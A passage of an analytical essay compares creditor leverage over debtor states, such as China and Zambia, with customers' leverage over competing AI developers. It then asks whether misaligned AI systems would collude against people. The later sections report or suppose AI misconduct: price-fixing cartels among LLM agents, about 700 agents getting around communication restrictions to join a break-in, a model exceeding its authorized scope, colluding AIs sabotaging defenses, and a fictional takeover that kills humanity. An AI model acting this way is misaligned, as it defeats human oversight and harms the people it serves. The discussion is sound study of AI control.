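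Her explanation is that China and the Western donors mostly paid for different things. Chinese banks financed dams and pipelines, while Western aid went largely to health, education and other social services, and made up a large share of government budgets.

| Country | Chinese official finance, 2000–2011 (% of national income) | Aid from established donors, 2000–2011 (% of national income) | Aid in 2011 (% of central government spending) |
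|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 5.3 | 9.0 | 26.1 |
| Tanzania | 0.4 | 11.4 | 43.6 |
| Uganda | 0.6 | 13.1 | 49.5 |

The Chinese figure for Ghana is too high because it includes large loans at commercial rates. A Ugandan minister could threaten to give China a dam contract, but could not threaten to have China pay for the clinics. Swedlund did find that governments often preferred Chinese finance when China and the World Bank competed directly, as they did over dams.

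The World Bank's total lending seems to have changed little in response to China. Humphrey and Michaelowa's *China in Africa*, which combines statistical tests with interviews in three countries, concludes that development banks lent each country about as much as before, regardless of China's involvement. But the Bank did change what it lent for. Zeitz (2021), in *Emulate or differentiate?*, found that infrastructure made up a larger share of the Bank's projects in countries that received more Chinese aid. A 2025 article, *Competitive infrastructure investment diffusion*, also describes established lenders selectively copying Chinese practice to stay competitive.

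Zeitz draws a stronger conclusion in her book *The Financial Statecraft of Borrowers*, which covers private bondholders as well as China. In her summary of the book, *African Governments, New Creditors, and the Politics of Aid and Finance* (2025), she writes that African governments gained leverage "in ways many would not expect". In a review, Ouahioune calls the book's evidence impressively comprehensive. Zeitz's claim is compatible with Swedlund's survey if the gains came in particular negotiations and officials did not see them as a general loss of power for donors.

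Taken together, the studies make a small effect in Africa likely. The headline figure of 15 percent should not carry much weight.

### Who gains from fewer conditions?

As with Yuan Shikai's loans, the leverage belonged to whoever held office, and citizens may not be better off when their government uses it to escape a condition. McLean found the clearest effects for conditions on how governments manage and account for public money, which an official who wants to hide spending has good reason to resist.

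But the Bank often failed to enforce its conditions. Hernandez cites a study by Svensson of about 200 adjustment programs, which found that the Bank's payments did not depend on whether governments carried out the reforms. Another study, by Kilby, found that poor compliance reduced payments only for countries that were not political allies of the United States. The public would lose very little if the Bank dropped a condition that nobody enforced.

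The World Bank's conditions may have done some good by making it somewhat harder for leaders to favor their own ethnic group, according to SAIS-CARI's *Development Finance & Distributive Politics*, which compares where Chinese and World Bank money went within countries. This effect weakened when political competition increased, and a country's own institutions mattered more than the Bank's conditions.

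Quick loans with few questions can also turn out badly for the borrower. In 2011 Ghana agreed to borrow $3 billion from the China Development Bank and to supply 13,000 barrels of oil a day in connection with the loan. After the oil price fell, the bank reportedly asked for 2,000 more. Ghana reportedly canceled half the loan, saying that it had been misled and that the cost was too high.

The older lenders also kept some leverage, because only they could cancel the debts owed to them. In 2008 the Democratic Republic of the Congo negotiated a $9.2 billion deal in which Chinese companies would build infrastructure in return for minerals. The deal would have disqualified the country from debt relief it needed from the World Bank, the IMF and Western governments, so Congo cut the infrastructure loans to $3 billion and dropped the pledge of mining assets.

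### Zambia's creditors after 2020

Zambia, a copper exporter in southern Africa, had several kinds of creditors when it defaulted. Between 2012 and 2015 it had sold $3 billion of bonds to international investors. It also owed about $6 billion to Chinese lenders, and smaller sums to Western governments, commercial banks and the World Bank.

In September 2020, with the pandemic cutting its income, Zambia asked its bondholders to defer interest payments for six months. They feared that it would use the savings to pay Chinese lenders, whose loan terms they could not see, and in November they refused. Zambia then missed a payment of $42.5 million and defaulted. Secrecy made such fears hard to resolve. According to the Center for Global Development, Chinese loan contracts often contained secrecy clauses, and many included terms meant to avoid equal treatment with other creditors in a restructuring.

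Such negotiations had usually gone through the Paris Club, a group of mostly Western creditor governments that China has not joined. In November 2020 the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, adopted the Common Framework for poor countries with too much debt. The debtor first agrees on a program with the IMF, which estimates how much debt the country can carry. All the creditor governments form one committee and promise enough relief for the IMF to start lending. They then settle the terms, and the debtor must get its private creditors to accept terms at least as generous.

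Zambia applied in early 2021. It needed a series of consents:

| Date | Whose decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Creditor governments, with China and France as joint chairs | Promised relief |
| August 2022 | IMF board | Approved a $1.3 billion program |
| June 2023 | Creditor governments | Agreed on terms for $6.3 billion of debt |
| November 2023 | Creditor governments | Rejected Zambia's first deal with the bondholders |
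| June 2024 | Bondholders | Exchanged their $3 billion of bonds for new ones |

The process took more than three and a half years from the default, partly because creditors argued about who should share the losses. China wanted the World Bank and other development banks, which expect full repayment, to take losses too. Western governments refused, and in the spring of 2023 the two sides agreed that those banks would provide more cheap new loans instead. The parties also had to decide which Chinese debts counted as official. They classified about $1.7 billion of loans insured by a Chinese state company as commercial, which left them outside the governments' agreement.

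The governments gave Zambia until 2043 to repay them and cut the interest to 1 percent until 2037, with faster repayment if the economy did well. In October 2023 Zambia reached a deal with the bondholders, but the governments rejected it because they judged that it gave less relief than theirs. The veto delayed Zambia's recovery, but the bondholders eventually gave up about $840 million of their claims, some $140 million more than in the rejected deal. In 2025 Zambia was still arguing with two African development banks that said they were exempt from losses.

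Without the Common Framework, each group of creditors could have waited for the others to make concessions and then asked for full payment. A committee that included China partly ended this waiting, so coordination among creditors helped the debtor here. The committee worked slowly because its members did not trust one another and had no settled rules for dividing losses. Ghana defaulted in December 2022 and completed its restructuring with bondholders in less than two years, which suggests that the creditors learned from Zambia. But Ethiopia applied around the same time as Zambia, and its creditor governments agreed on the outline of a deal only in March 2025.

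A 2015 article, *Towards convergence and cooperation in the global development finance regime*, predicted that China and the Western donors would increasingly cooperate and leave African governments less room to play them off against each other. Zambia's committee only partly fits that prediction, because its members cooperated over old debts but still lent separately.

### Chinese lending now

Rival offers have become scarcer. Boston University researchers count more than $28 billion of Chinese loans to African borrowers in 2016 and about $2 billion in 2024. Parks (2024), in testimony to the US Congress titled *Competing with Belt and Road 2.0*, still called China the world's largest source of development finance. But its financing has become more commercial. The Center for Global Development reports that the share of China's overseas lending and grants generous enough to count as aid fell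 from 22 percent in 2000 to 1 percent in 2023.

An African finance minister who threatens to borrow from China instead is therefore less convincing than in 2016, particularly if the country is already behind on its Chinese loans. Many negotiations with Chinese banks now concern old loans. In October 2025 Kenya said it had converted its Chinese railway loans from dollars to yuan, and that it expected this to save about $215 million a year.

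## Competition among AI developers as leverage for their customers and for governments

The rivals here are AI developers, companies run by people, not misaligned AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors want revenue, market share and sometimes a government's goodwill, much as the banks in Paris and Berlin did. A firm or ministry that buys from them should be in a better position than a debtor state, because it pays as it goes, pledges no tax revenue, and owes only what its contract requires when it leaves a supplier.

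### How easily a customer can switch

Customers had several strong suppliers in the autumn of 2026. In September, Artificial Analysis, which combines test results into a single index, scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53. Google, Meta and SpaceX's xAI had also released new models that year. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that no company had a decisive lead in coding tools.

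A customer can also download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters, and run it on its own or rented computers. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that these models were about four months behind the best closed ones. No supplier can withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded.

An open-weight model limits the price a closed developer can charge, much as a rival loan limits a lender's demands. Suppose the newest closed model is worth 100 to a firm, and an open-weight model is worth 85 and costs 10 to run. The open-weight model would leave the firm with a net gain of 75, so the closed developer can charge at most 25. The limit rises to 35 if the firm already uses the closed model and would have to spend 10 on rewriting its software to switch. It also rises if open-weight models fall further behind closed ones.

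Prices for a given level of performance have fallen quickly. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Cheaper chips and more efficient models explain part of the fall, but a monopolist could have kept more of the savings. Customers that always need the newest model gain less, because few companies can supply one and they sometimes ration it, as OpenAI did when it first offered Astra to a limited set of organizations.

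How hard it is to switch suppliers depends on what the customer has built around the model. A company that only exchanges text with the model may need to change little more than a few lines of code. Switching takes longer if the company has tested and adjusted automated agents around one model's behavior, and longer still if the new supplier needs official approval. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the US Defense Department cleared it for top-secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

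### The Pentagon and Anthropic

That order came out of a dispute over contract terms. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of the restrictions, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every AI contract.

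Hegseth met Anthropic's executives on February 24 and told them the department "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. He gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and stop the department's partners from working with it. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

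A debtor state could threaten to borrow from its bankers' rivals, but it could not order its bankers to lend. The department's threat to use compulsion also suggests that it did not consider its other vendors full replacements. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's clause allowing use for all lawful purposes, and on February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. That night, within hours of the Pentagon's deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. The contract language it published allowed all lawful purposes and tied the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons to existing law and department policy. The Pentagon got its clause by turning to another supplier, much as the Ottomans avoided French auditors in 1910 by borrowing from German banks.

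In practice, replacing Claude took longer. The department barred contractors from using it but required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, a contradiction that Anthropic pointed out in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Officials kept negotiating after the ban and told the company that "we are very close here". The military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

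Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had declared it a supply chain risk under two laws. In August the California court ruled in Anthropic's favor on one designation. Judge Rita Lin wrote that the department could choose any vendor it liked but had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing the government. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

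Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Claude would fail to cooperate during a military operation. The dissenting judge thought the law required Anthropic to have bad intentions, but the majority did not. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely. Two days after the government's filing, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the department was not using Claude for "war activities".

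After the ruling, the government might use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. A developer that refuses a contract term therefore risks losing business with defense contractors as well as the contract itself. Anthropic says its exclusion cost it billions of dollars. But Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, so it could evidently survive without the department.

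Officials had the leverage in this dispute. People whom the government might use AI to watch had an interest in Anthropic's restrictions, but competition among suppliers made it easier for the department to avoid those restrictions. If OpenAI and Google had insisted on the same wording, the department would have had to accept it, do without all three companies' models or force a company to comply. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in a personal capacity.

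### OpenAI and Cursor

A supplier can also stop serving a customer. Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several developers. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company behind it on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying Cursor on November 12 and would not provide it with any new models. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, about eleven weeks.

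OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, since Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated them. IDC describes the danger as distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. SpaceX could have used the large amount of code that OpenAI's models write in Cursor to improve xAI's Grok models. Nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to leave Cursor, because it sells a competing coding tool, Codex.

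Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served only about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic, according to the International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He had reason to play down the loss of access, but programmers could still reach OpenAI's models from Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI accounts or going through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

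According to AI Central's *Access Revoked*, Anthropic restricted Claude in another coding tool, Windsurf, in June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly thinking of buying Windsurf. Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude. IDC suggests that Anthropic treated Cursor differently because Anthropic relied on SpaceX for computing capacity. TechCrunch put Anthropic's payments to SpaceX at $1.25 billion a month, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*.

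On November 12 OpenAI extended Cursor's access to its models instead of ending it. On December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor as Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement strengthened protections around the use of its models and their outputs, but gave few details. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

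OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. TechCrunch guessed that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public, and that SpaceX may have hoped to rent it data centers. Cursor's alternatives probably helped too. Because programmers could use Claude or Grok in the same window, OpenAI stood to lose a sales channel without doing much damage to its competitor. A smaller firm that relied on a single model would have had a much harder eleven weeks and no data centers to offer.

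Switching developers would not have helped a customer that wanted to train a competing model. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its models for that purpose, and OpenAI observed that xAI's terms were similar to its own. Each developer had its own reason to write such a ban, so they did not need an agreement to arrive at similar terms.

### States between American and Chinese suppliers

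Governments outside the United States and China can often choose between American and Chinese models. Chinese developers were strong in open-weight models in 2026. In September, Xiaomi reported that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of two other Chinese models and about twelve points behind Claude Opus 5.5. A ministry can download such a model without negotiating with Beijing, and the developer then has few ways to attach conditions.

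Chips are harder to replace than models. Most advanced AI chips come from the American company Nvidia, and from 2023 the United States required export licenses for sales to some countries, including the Gulf states. A government could therefore have rival offers of AI models and still need American consent to buy the chips.

In April 2024, Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates. *The New York Times* reported that G42 would be able to sell Microsoft services that ran on advanced chips, and that it had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. G42's links with China had given it a concession to offer, but it could make that concession only once.

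Malaysia had less success. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would run a national AI service on chips from Huawei, a Chinese company. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later, Bloomberg reported.

In July 2025 Trump ordered a program to export American chips, models and software in packages. A package may save a small country time and money, but it will make each part harder to replace. A government that runs Chinese open-weight models on American chips depends on Washington for new hardware, but it can change models when it likes.

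In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to Axios. Cooperation on accidents need not harm other countries, but they would lose leverage if Washington and Beijing agreed on which countries each would supply, much as Britain and Russia divided railway concessions in China between them in 1899.

### Agreements on safety, pace and price

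American developers have been discussing coordination of their own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others.

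Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, the news agency ANI reported. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Each company can arrange these without agreeing with the others on release dates or prices. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, and in early October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

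If AI developers agree on measures such as paying for auditors, their customers keep most of their leverage. Prices may rise a little, but each company still has to compete on price, quality and terms. An agreement on prices or contract terms would remove the rival offers, as the bank consortium did for China's large loans in 1912.

An agreement on the pace of development would have a less certain effect on customers' leverage. If the leading American developers stopped improving their models for four months while everyone else continued, open-weight models would roughly catch up, on Epoch AI's estimate, and customers would have better alternatives. The gain would be smaller if the open-weight developers depend on distilling the leaders' models. If the agreement also bound the companies that were behind, it would preserve the leaders' advantage.

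Companies that agree on pace also have to check that everyone complies. They would need to know about one another's training runs, computing capacity and release plans, or have someone they trusted inspect this information. The same information would help them avoid undercutting each other. Outside evaluators who reported only whether a company had kept its promise would reduce this risk of collusion.

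American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, even for the sake of safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, on the grounds that low bids would lead to careless work and unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

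Companies can also use an agreement on pace to delay safety improvements. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development and installation of pollution controls. The companies settled the case that year without admitting the charge. By cooperating, they had apparently avoided the pressure of competing against a cleaner car.

Amodei's supporters can reply that competition is already weakening safety. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that in February 2026 the company dropped this promise for cases where it had no significant lead over a competitor. Supporters can also cite the Pentagon dispute, in which Hegseth argued against Anthropic's restrictions by pointing to less demanding vendors.

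A developer can still slow down without an agreement with its competitors. Meta delayed its model, and in September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters. But a company that waits long while its competitors keep selling will lose customers, and its managers know this when they judge how serious a test result is.

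If a government set the safety rules, developers would not have to settle them privately. The British MP Laurence Ginnell proposed a similar approach to Chinese loans in 1912. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Strict rules can themselves reduce competition if only the largest companies can afford to comply, so customers would have an interest in what any required tests cover and how much they cost.

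The government would also have to want the restrictions. In November, the administration that had signed the accord in September was still defending its decision to exclude Anthropic over two limits on what its own officials could do with Claude.

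## Whether many AI systems would compete for human favor or act together

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers because the people who run them want revenue. An AI system that pursued its own goals might not compete for them. If several such systems, built by different developers and misaligned in different ways, came to manage investments, run factories and write most of the world's software, people who could not control any of them might still hope to set them against each other, as Abdulhamid and Li Hongzhang tried to do with the stronger powers they faced.

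Nobody has been in this position, so the debate rests on reasoning and a few small experiments. Most participants accept that misaligned systems would want different things. They disagree about whether the systems could trust one another more than people, and about how long people would have anything to offer them.

### Drexler on preventing collusion

People who suspect that a powerful AI system has given them a deceptive plan could ask a second system to check it, but this doesn't help if the two collude. Some researchers have dismissed the idea for that reason. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that they had given up too early, because collusion depends on circumstances, many of which the people who build AI systems can choose. He repeated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which lists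 six such circumstances. The last column of the table applies them to the foreign banks that lent to China.

| Circumstance | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | Foreign banks in China, 1895–1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | There are few | There are many | Two banks at first, later six groups |
| Effect of one defector | The rest can carry on | The plot fails unless everyone joins | Crisp could still lend on his own |
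| Histories and aims | They are similar | They differ or conflict | All wanted repayment, but their governments had different aims |
| Communication | Anyone can talk to anyone | Information passes through a few channels | Letters, telegrams and meetings |
| Dealings | They repeat, and each party sees what the others did | Each decision stands alone and is hard to observe | One loan after another, on terms the others soon learned |
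| Knowledge of all this | Everyone has it | The parties lack it | Written agreements |

The bankers had nearly every advantage, and even so they needed their governments' help against one London stockbroker.

Drexler would give AI systems as few of these advantages as possible. Several systems, trained on different data, would propose competing plans, and others would earn rewards for finding faults in them. Each would see only the information its task required and remember nothing from earlier problems, so it could not repay a favor or punish a betrayal. People would choose among the plans, specialized systems would carry them out in small steps, and others would monitor the work. A plot to deceive people would fail if even one critic reported it. Drexler thinks companies would build systems this way anyway, because competing proposals and independent critics produce better answers.

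The proposal depends on people controlling what each system sees and remembers. That is plausible for systems that answer questions inside a laboratory, but not for systems that own property, remember their past dealings and do business with one another every day. Such systems would have most of the bankers' advantages. Drexler's argument is therefore more useful as advice on how to avoid depending on misaligned AI systems than as a way to bargain with them later.

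### Would AI systems respect human property?

AI systems may also have economic reasons not to unite against people. A system that can earn a lot by selling its work has little need to steal, and an attempt to seize power might fail. Systems that own property would want laws that protect it, and if they confiscated what people owned, each would have to worry that its own property could be taken next. Older models would have particular reason to worry, because newer ones would overtake them just as they had overtaken people. Human societies rarely take the savings of citizens over eighty, although most of them no longer work. On this view, some AI systems might coordinate extremely well with each other without dividing friends from enemies by whether they are human.

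The creditor powers' record in China counts against the argument that property rules among AI systems would also protect people. The powers respected one another's leases and railway concessions while taking China's harbors. AI systems could likewise enforce contracts among themselves and leave people out, unless they thought that excluding people would weaken the rules they relied on.

A misaligned system might also obey the law only until it could safely break it. The economic argument is strongest if power stays spread among many systems for a long time, so that each has to consider how the others would react to a theft.

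### Yudkowsky on agreements among AI systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for about two decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, expects capable systems to reach agreements with each other. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a reply to him, summarizes his view that AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) would minimize conflict among themselves, and that each would get at least as much as it could have won by fighting. In the ideal version, they would read one another's code, negotiate shares that reflected their strength, and adopt a single utility function (a numerical ranking of possible outcomes) that put the agreement into effect.

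People would be left out of an agreement between AI systems because they could not read a system's code well enough to know whether it would keep a promise. Yudkowsky thinks it is arrogant to expect twenty systems much smarter than their makers to betray each other when all twenty could do better by cooperating.

Different goals would not prevent AI systems from joining forces. Suppose systems A and B want entirely different things, and each values control of all the world's resources at 100. If people stay in charge, each system gets 10. If A and B join forces and divide everything equally, each gets 50. Both prefer the second outcome, even though neither cares about the other's goals. They would have nothing to gain by joining forces only if each system's gain were exactly the other's loss.

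But people can make offers too. They could promise A 60 to help them against B. B could respond by offering A 70, or by offering people a better deal than they have with A. If any two of the three parties can defeat the third, no division is stable, because the party left out can always win over one of the others by offering a little more. People would then be as likely to end up on the winning side as either system.

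Mutual gain is therefore not enough reason to expect A and B to form a coalition. They must also either be able to win whatever people do or trust each other's promises more than people's. People keep their leverage only while their support can change who wins, so if people and A together could not beat B, A has no reason to listen to them.

Promises between systems might be less reliable than Yudkowsky expects. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* points out that a system's values will probably not take the form of an explicit utility function, which would make them hard to merge with another system's. A system may also be unsure whether another is actually running the code it shows. Researchers cannot reliably predict a present-day model's behavior from the billions of numbers that make it up. A sufficiently capable system might learn to do so, but for a time powerful systems might still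 have to guess at each other's intentions.

Two parties can also understand each other very well and still work against each other. Opposing lawyers share training, vocabulary and a long history of dealings that their clients lack, and most still represent their clients faithfully. But courts and licensing bodies can punish them if they do not. People would need similar authority over AI systems, and a body that relied on those same systems for advice might not be able to exercise it.

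### The deal in "AI 2027" and Buterin's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others described a deal between AI systems in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and China's leading company is called DeepCent. In one of the two endings, neither company learns how to make its systems loyal. The American and Chinese systems make a deal and replace themselves with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which both governments accept as a way of keeping the peace. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

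In this story, each government believes that its own AI system is negotiating on its behalf, as Edward Grey negotiated for Britain. The systems instead use the rivalry between the two countries to make an agreement with each other that serves neither.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts most of the scenario for the sake of argument but challenges its ending. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest system can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fill buildings with air filters, ultraviolet lamps and virus detectors.

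Buterin gives a rough calculation for airborne diseases. Better air might cut transmission by a factor of four, prompt warnings to infected people by a factor of three, and modest improvements to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it eighteenfold. A person with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, infects some 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An eighteenfold reduction would bring this down to one or fewer, and an outbreak would stop growing. An engineered disease could be worse than measles. But he thinks defenses need not be perfect, because a system that already held a powerful position would hesitate to launch an attack that might partly fail.

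Buterin sets three conditions. Local authorities must run their own physical security, free of Consensus-1's control. Consensus-1 must not be able to hack every country's defenses at once. It must not dominate public information so completely that nobody tries to resist. To meet the last condition, he wants people to have their own loyal AI systems that can warn them of manipulation. He concludes that governments should spread AI capabilities widely, because defense becomes hopeless when one actor gets far ahead.

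Buterin's plan is a balance of power in which at least one strong system works for people. Kokotajlo (2025), who shared the essay on LessWrong in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, points out that this would not help if every strong system were misaligned. He says that in the ending Buterin criticizes, nobody ever works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He agrees that a company with a loyal system could prepare defenses in time, but he fears a six-month lag would be too long. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one had a trustworthy system. He doubts this would happen, because making a system trustworthy would probably delay a company by more than three months.

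Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, thought a six-month delay mattered less because any takeover would involve years of physical construction. For the same reason, he saw Buterin's argument as a case against merging AI projects.

Abram Demski raised the separate problem that the best AI systems would design the defenses and, if they were colluding, could do poor work on the ones that mattered. He added that even hundreds of AI companies might not provide real variety, because they would all train their systems with similar methods on similar data. This is also a difficulty for Drexler, who needs the AI systems acting as critics to be different enough not to share hidden aims.

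Davidson suggested that a company could ask human experts and its AI system separately for the fifty most promising defensive projects, and treat a brilliant idea missing from the system's list as evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo replied that employees would argue over what an omission proved, and that most would not conclude that the system was dangerous. He seems right about a single omission. A pattern of omissions would be harder to explain away, but the company would have to look for one.

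### Experiments with language models

Researchers have tested whether current models collude, mostly in simulated markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The agents could not message each other, but they saw past prices and their own profits. In the standard version of this market, each product costs 1 to supply, sellers who compete fully charge about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93.

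The agents settled well above the competitive price. The researchers had instructed them to seek long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went, and an agent charged less when reminded that lower prices bring more sales. In their notes, the agents often wrote about avoiding a price war.

Kushal Agrawal, Verona Teo and colleagues tested how communication affects collusion among AI agents in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025). The agents sold goods in a simulated market where buyers and sellers continually posted offers. Sellers colluded more when they could message each other, and some models colluded more readily than others. Oversight and urgent demands from a superior also affected their behavior.

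In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, described a simulated vending-machine business in which Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to charge the same prices. Claude also exploited a member of this cartel, selling it stock at a steep markup when it ran short.

These results fit Drexler's list. A pricing game has few sellers, many rounds and visible moves, which make collusion easy, and the agents colluded without talking. The results do not show that AI systems favor each other over people. The researchers had told the agents to earn money, and a human manager with the same instructions might also have stopped undercutting a competitor. But customers could lose the benefit of having several suppliers if all of them let AI agents set their prices.

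A break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, involved far more agents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack in July 2026, and OpenAI later found that its own agents had probably carried it out. In August, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published its findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages during a security test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. All of the agents were OpenAI's, so the findings are weak evidence about whether rival developers' systems would work together. They are more relevant to Drexler's proposal to restrict communication, since these agents got around the restrictions on theirs.

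### What could people offer?

Creditor powers bargained with the sultan because he could grant them things that were hard to take by force, such as a railway concession that his officials and courts would honor. Each power also had to worry that he would grant it to a rival instead. People would have similar leverage over rival AI systems only if they controlled something that the systems wanted and could not all have.

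Computing capacity fits this description. A data center that runs one system at full capacity has no room for another. As long as people own the chips, supply the electricity and can turn the machines off, a system that refuses reasonable terms may lose its place to a competitor. People can also decide which systems get access to banks, laboratories and weapons, and which ones to retrain or delete. A system with its own goals would have reason to offer people more than a rival does in return for computing capacity and access, for instance by working harder or revealing that the rival was planning a theft.

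Most of this leverage would disappear if AI systems could run the power plants and chip factories themselves. People might still legally own the machines, but systems strong enough to hold them would not need their permission. China's signature on a railway contract in Manchuria had similarly little effect after the Russo-Japanese agreement of 1910.

Participants in the LessWrong discussion disagreed about whether people could strike a deal before that point. Lukas Finnveden argued that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one among them, would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. The commenter GideonF thought that one of three such systems might prefer to help people defeat the other two in return for, say, 80 percent of all future resources, since a three-way split would give it only a third.

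On those figures, a system that was sure of getting its third would accept the human offer if it saw more than a 42 percent chance that people would win with its help and then keep their promise. If people offered only 10 percent, it would refuse even if it were certain of both. Finnveden agreed that the outcome was uncertain, but doubted that humanity would credibly offer such a large share. A smaller share might be enough for a system with modest wants, which would gain little from a second galaxy once it had the first. It would care more about whether it would actually receive what it was promised.

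Thane Ruthenis objected that people could not enforce a deal with a superintelligence or check that it was genuine. The system would betray them once they were no longer useful, and any tools it gave them to verify its honesty would have hidden flaws. This objection is convincing for a system far more capable than all human institutions combined, but less so for a weaker one whose computers people still control, because they could pay it in installments and stop if it cheated.

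People might also find it easier than AI systems to make believable promises. They have courts, contracts and a record of keeping some agreements, whereas systems plotting to seize power would each have to trust a party that was already lying to everyone else. But no country's law now lets an AI system own property or sue, and a later government could easily cancel a promise made by a few engineers. A large deal would probably need a government's support while the systems were still weak enough for people to refuse them.

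### Losing influence without a conspiracy

People could lose their leverage even if AI systems never plotted together. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy, and workers receive about 60 percent of its income. Companies have to pay workers, who then spend the money on things they want. Governments depend on citizens for taxes and soldiers.

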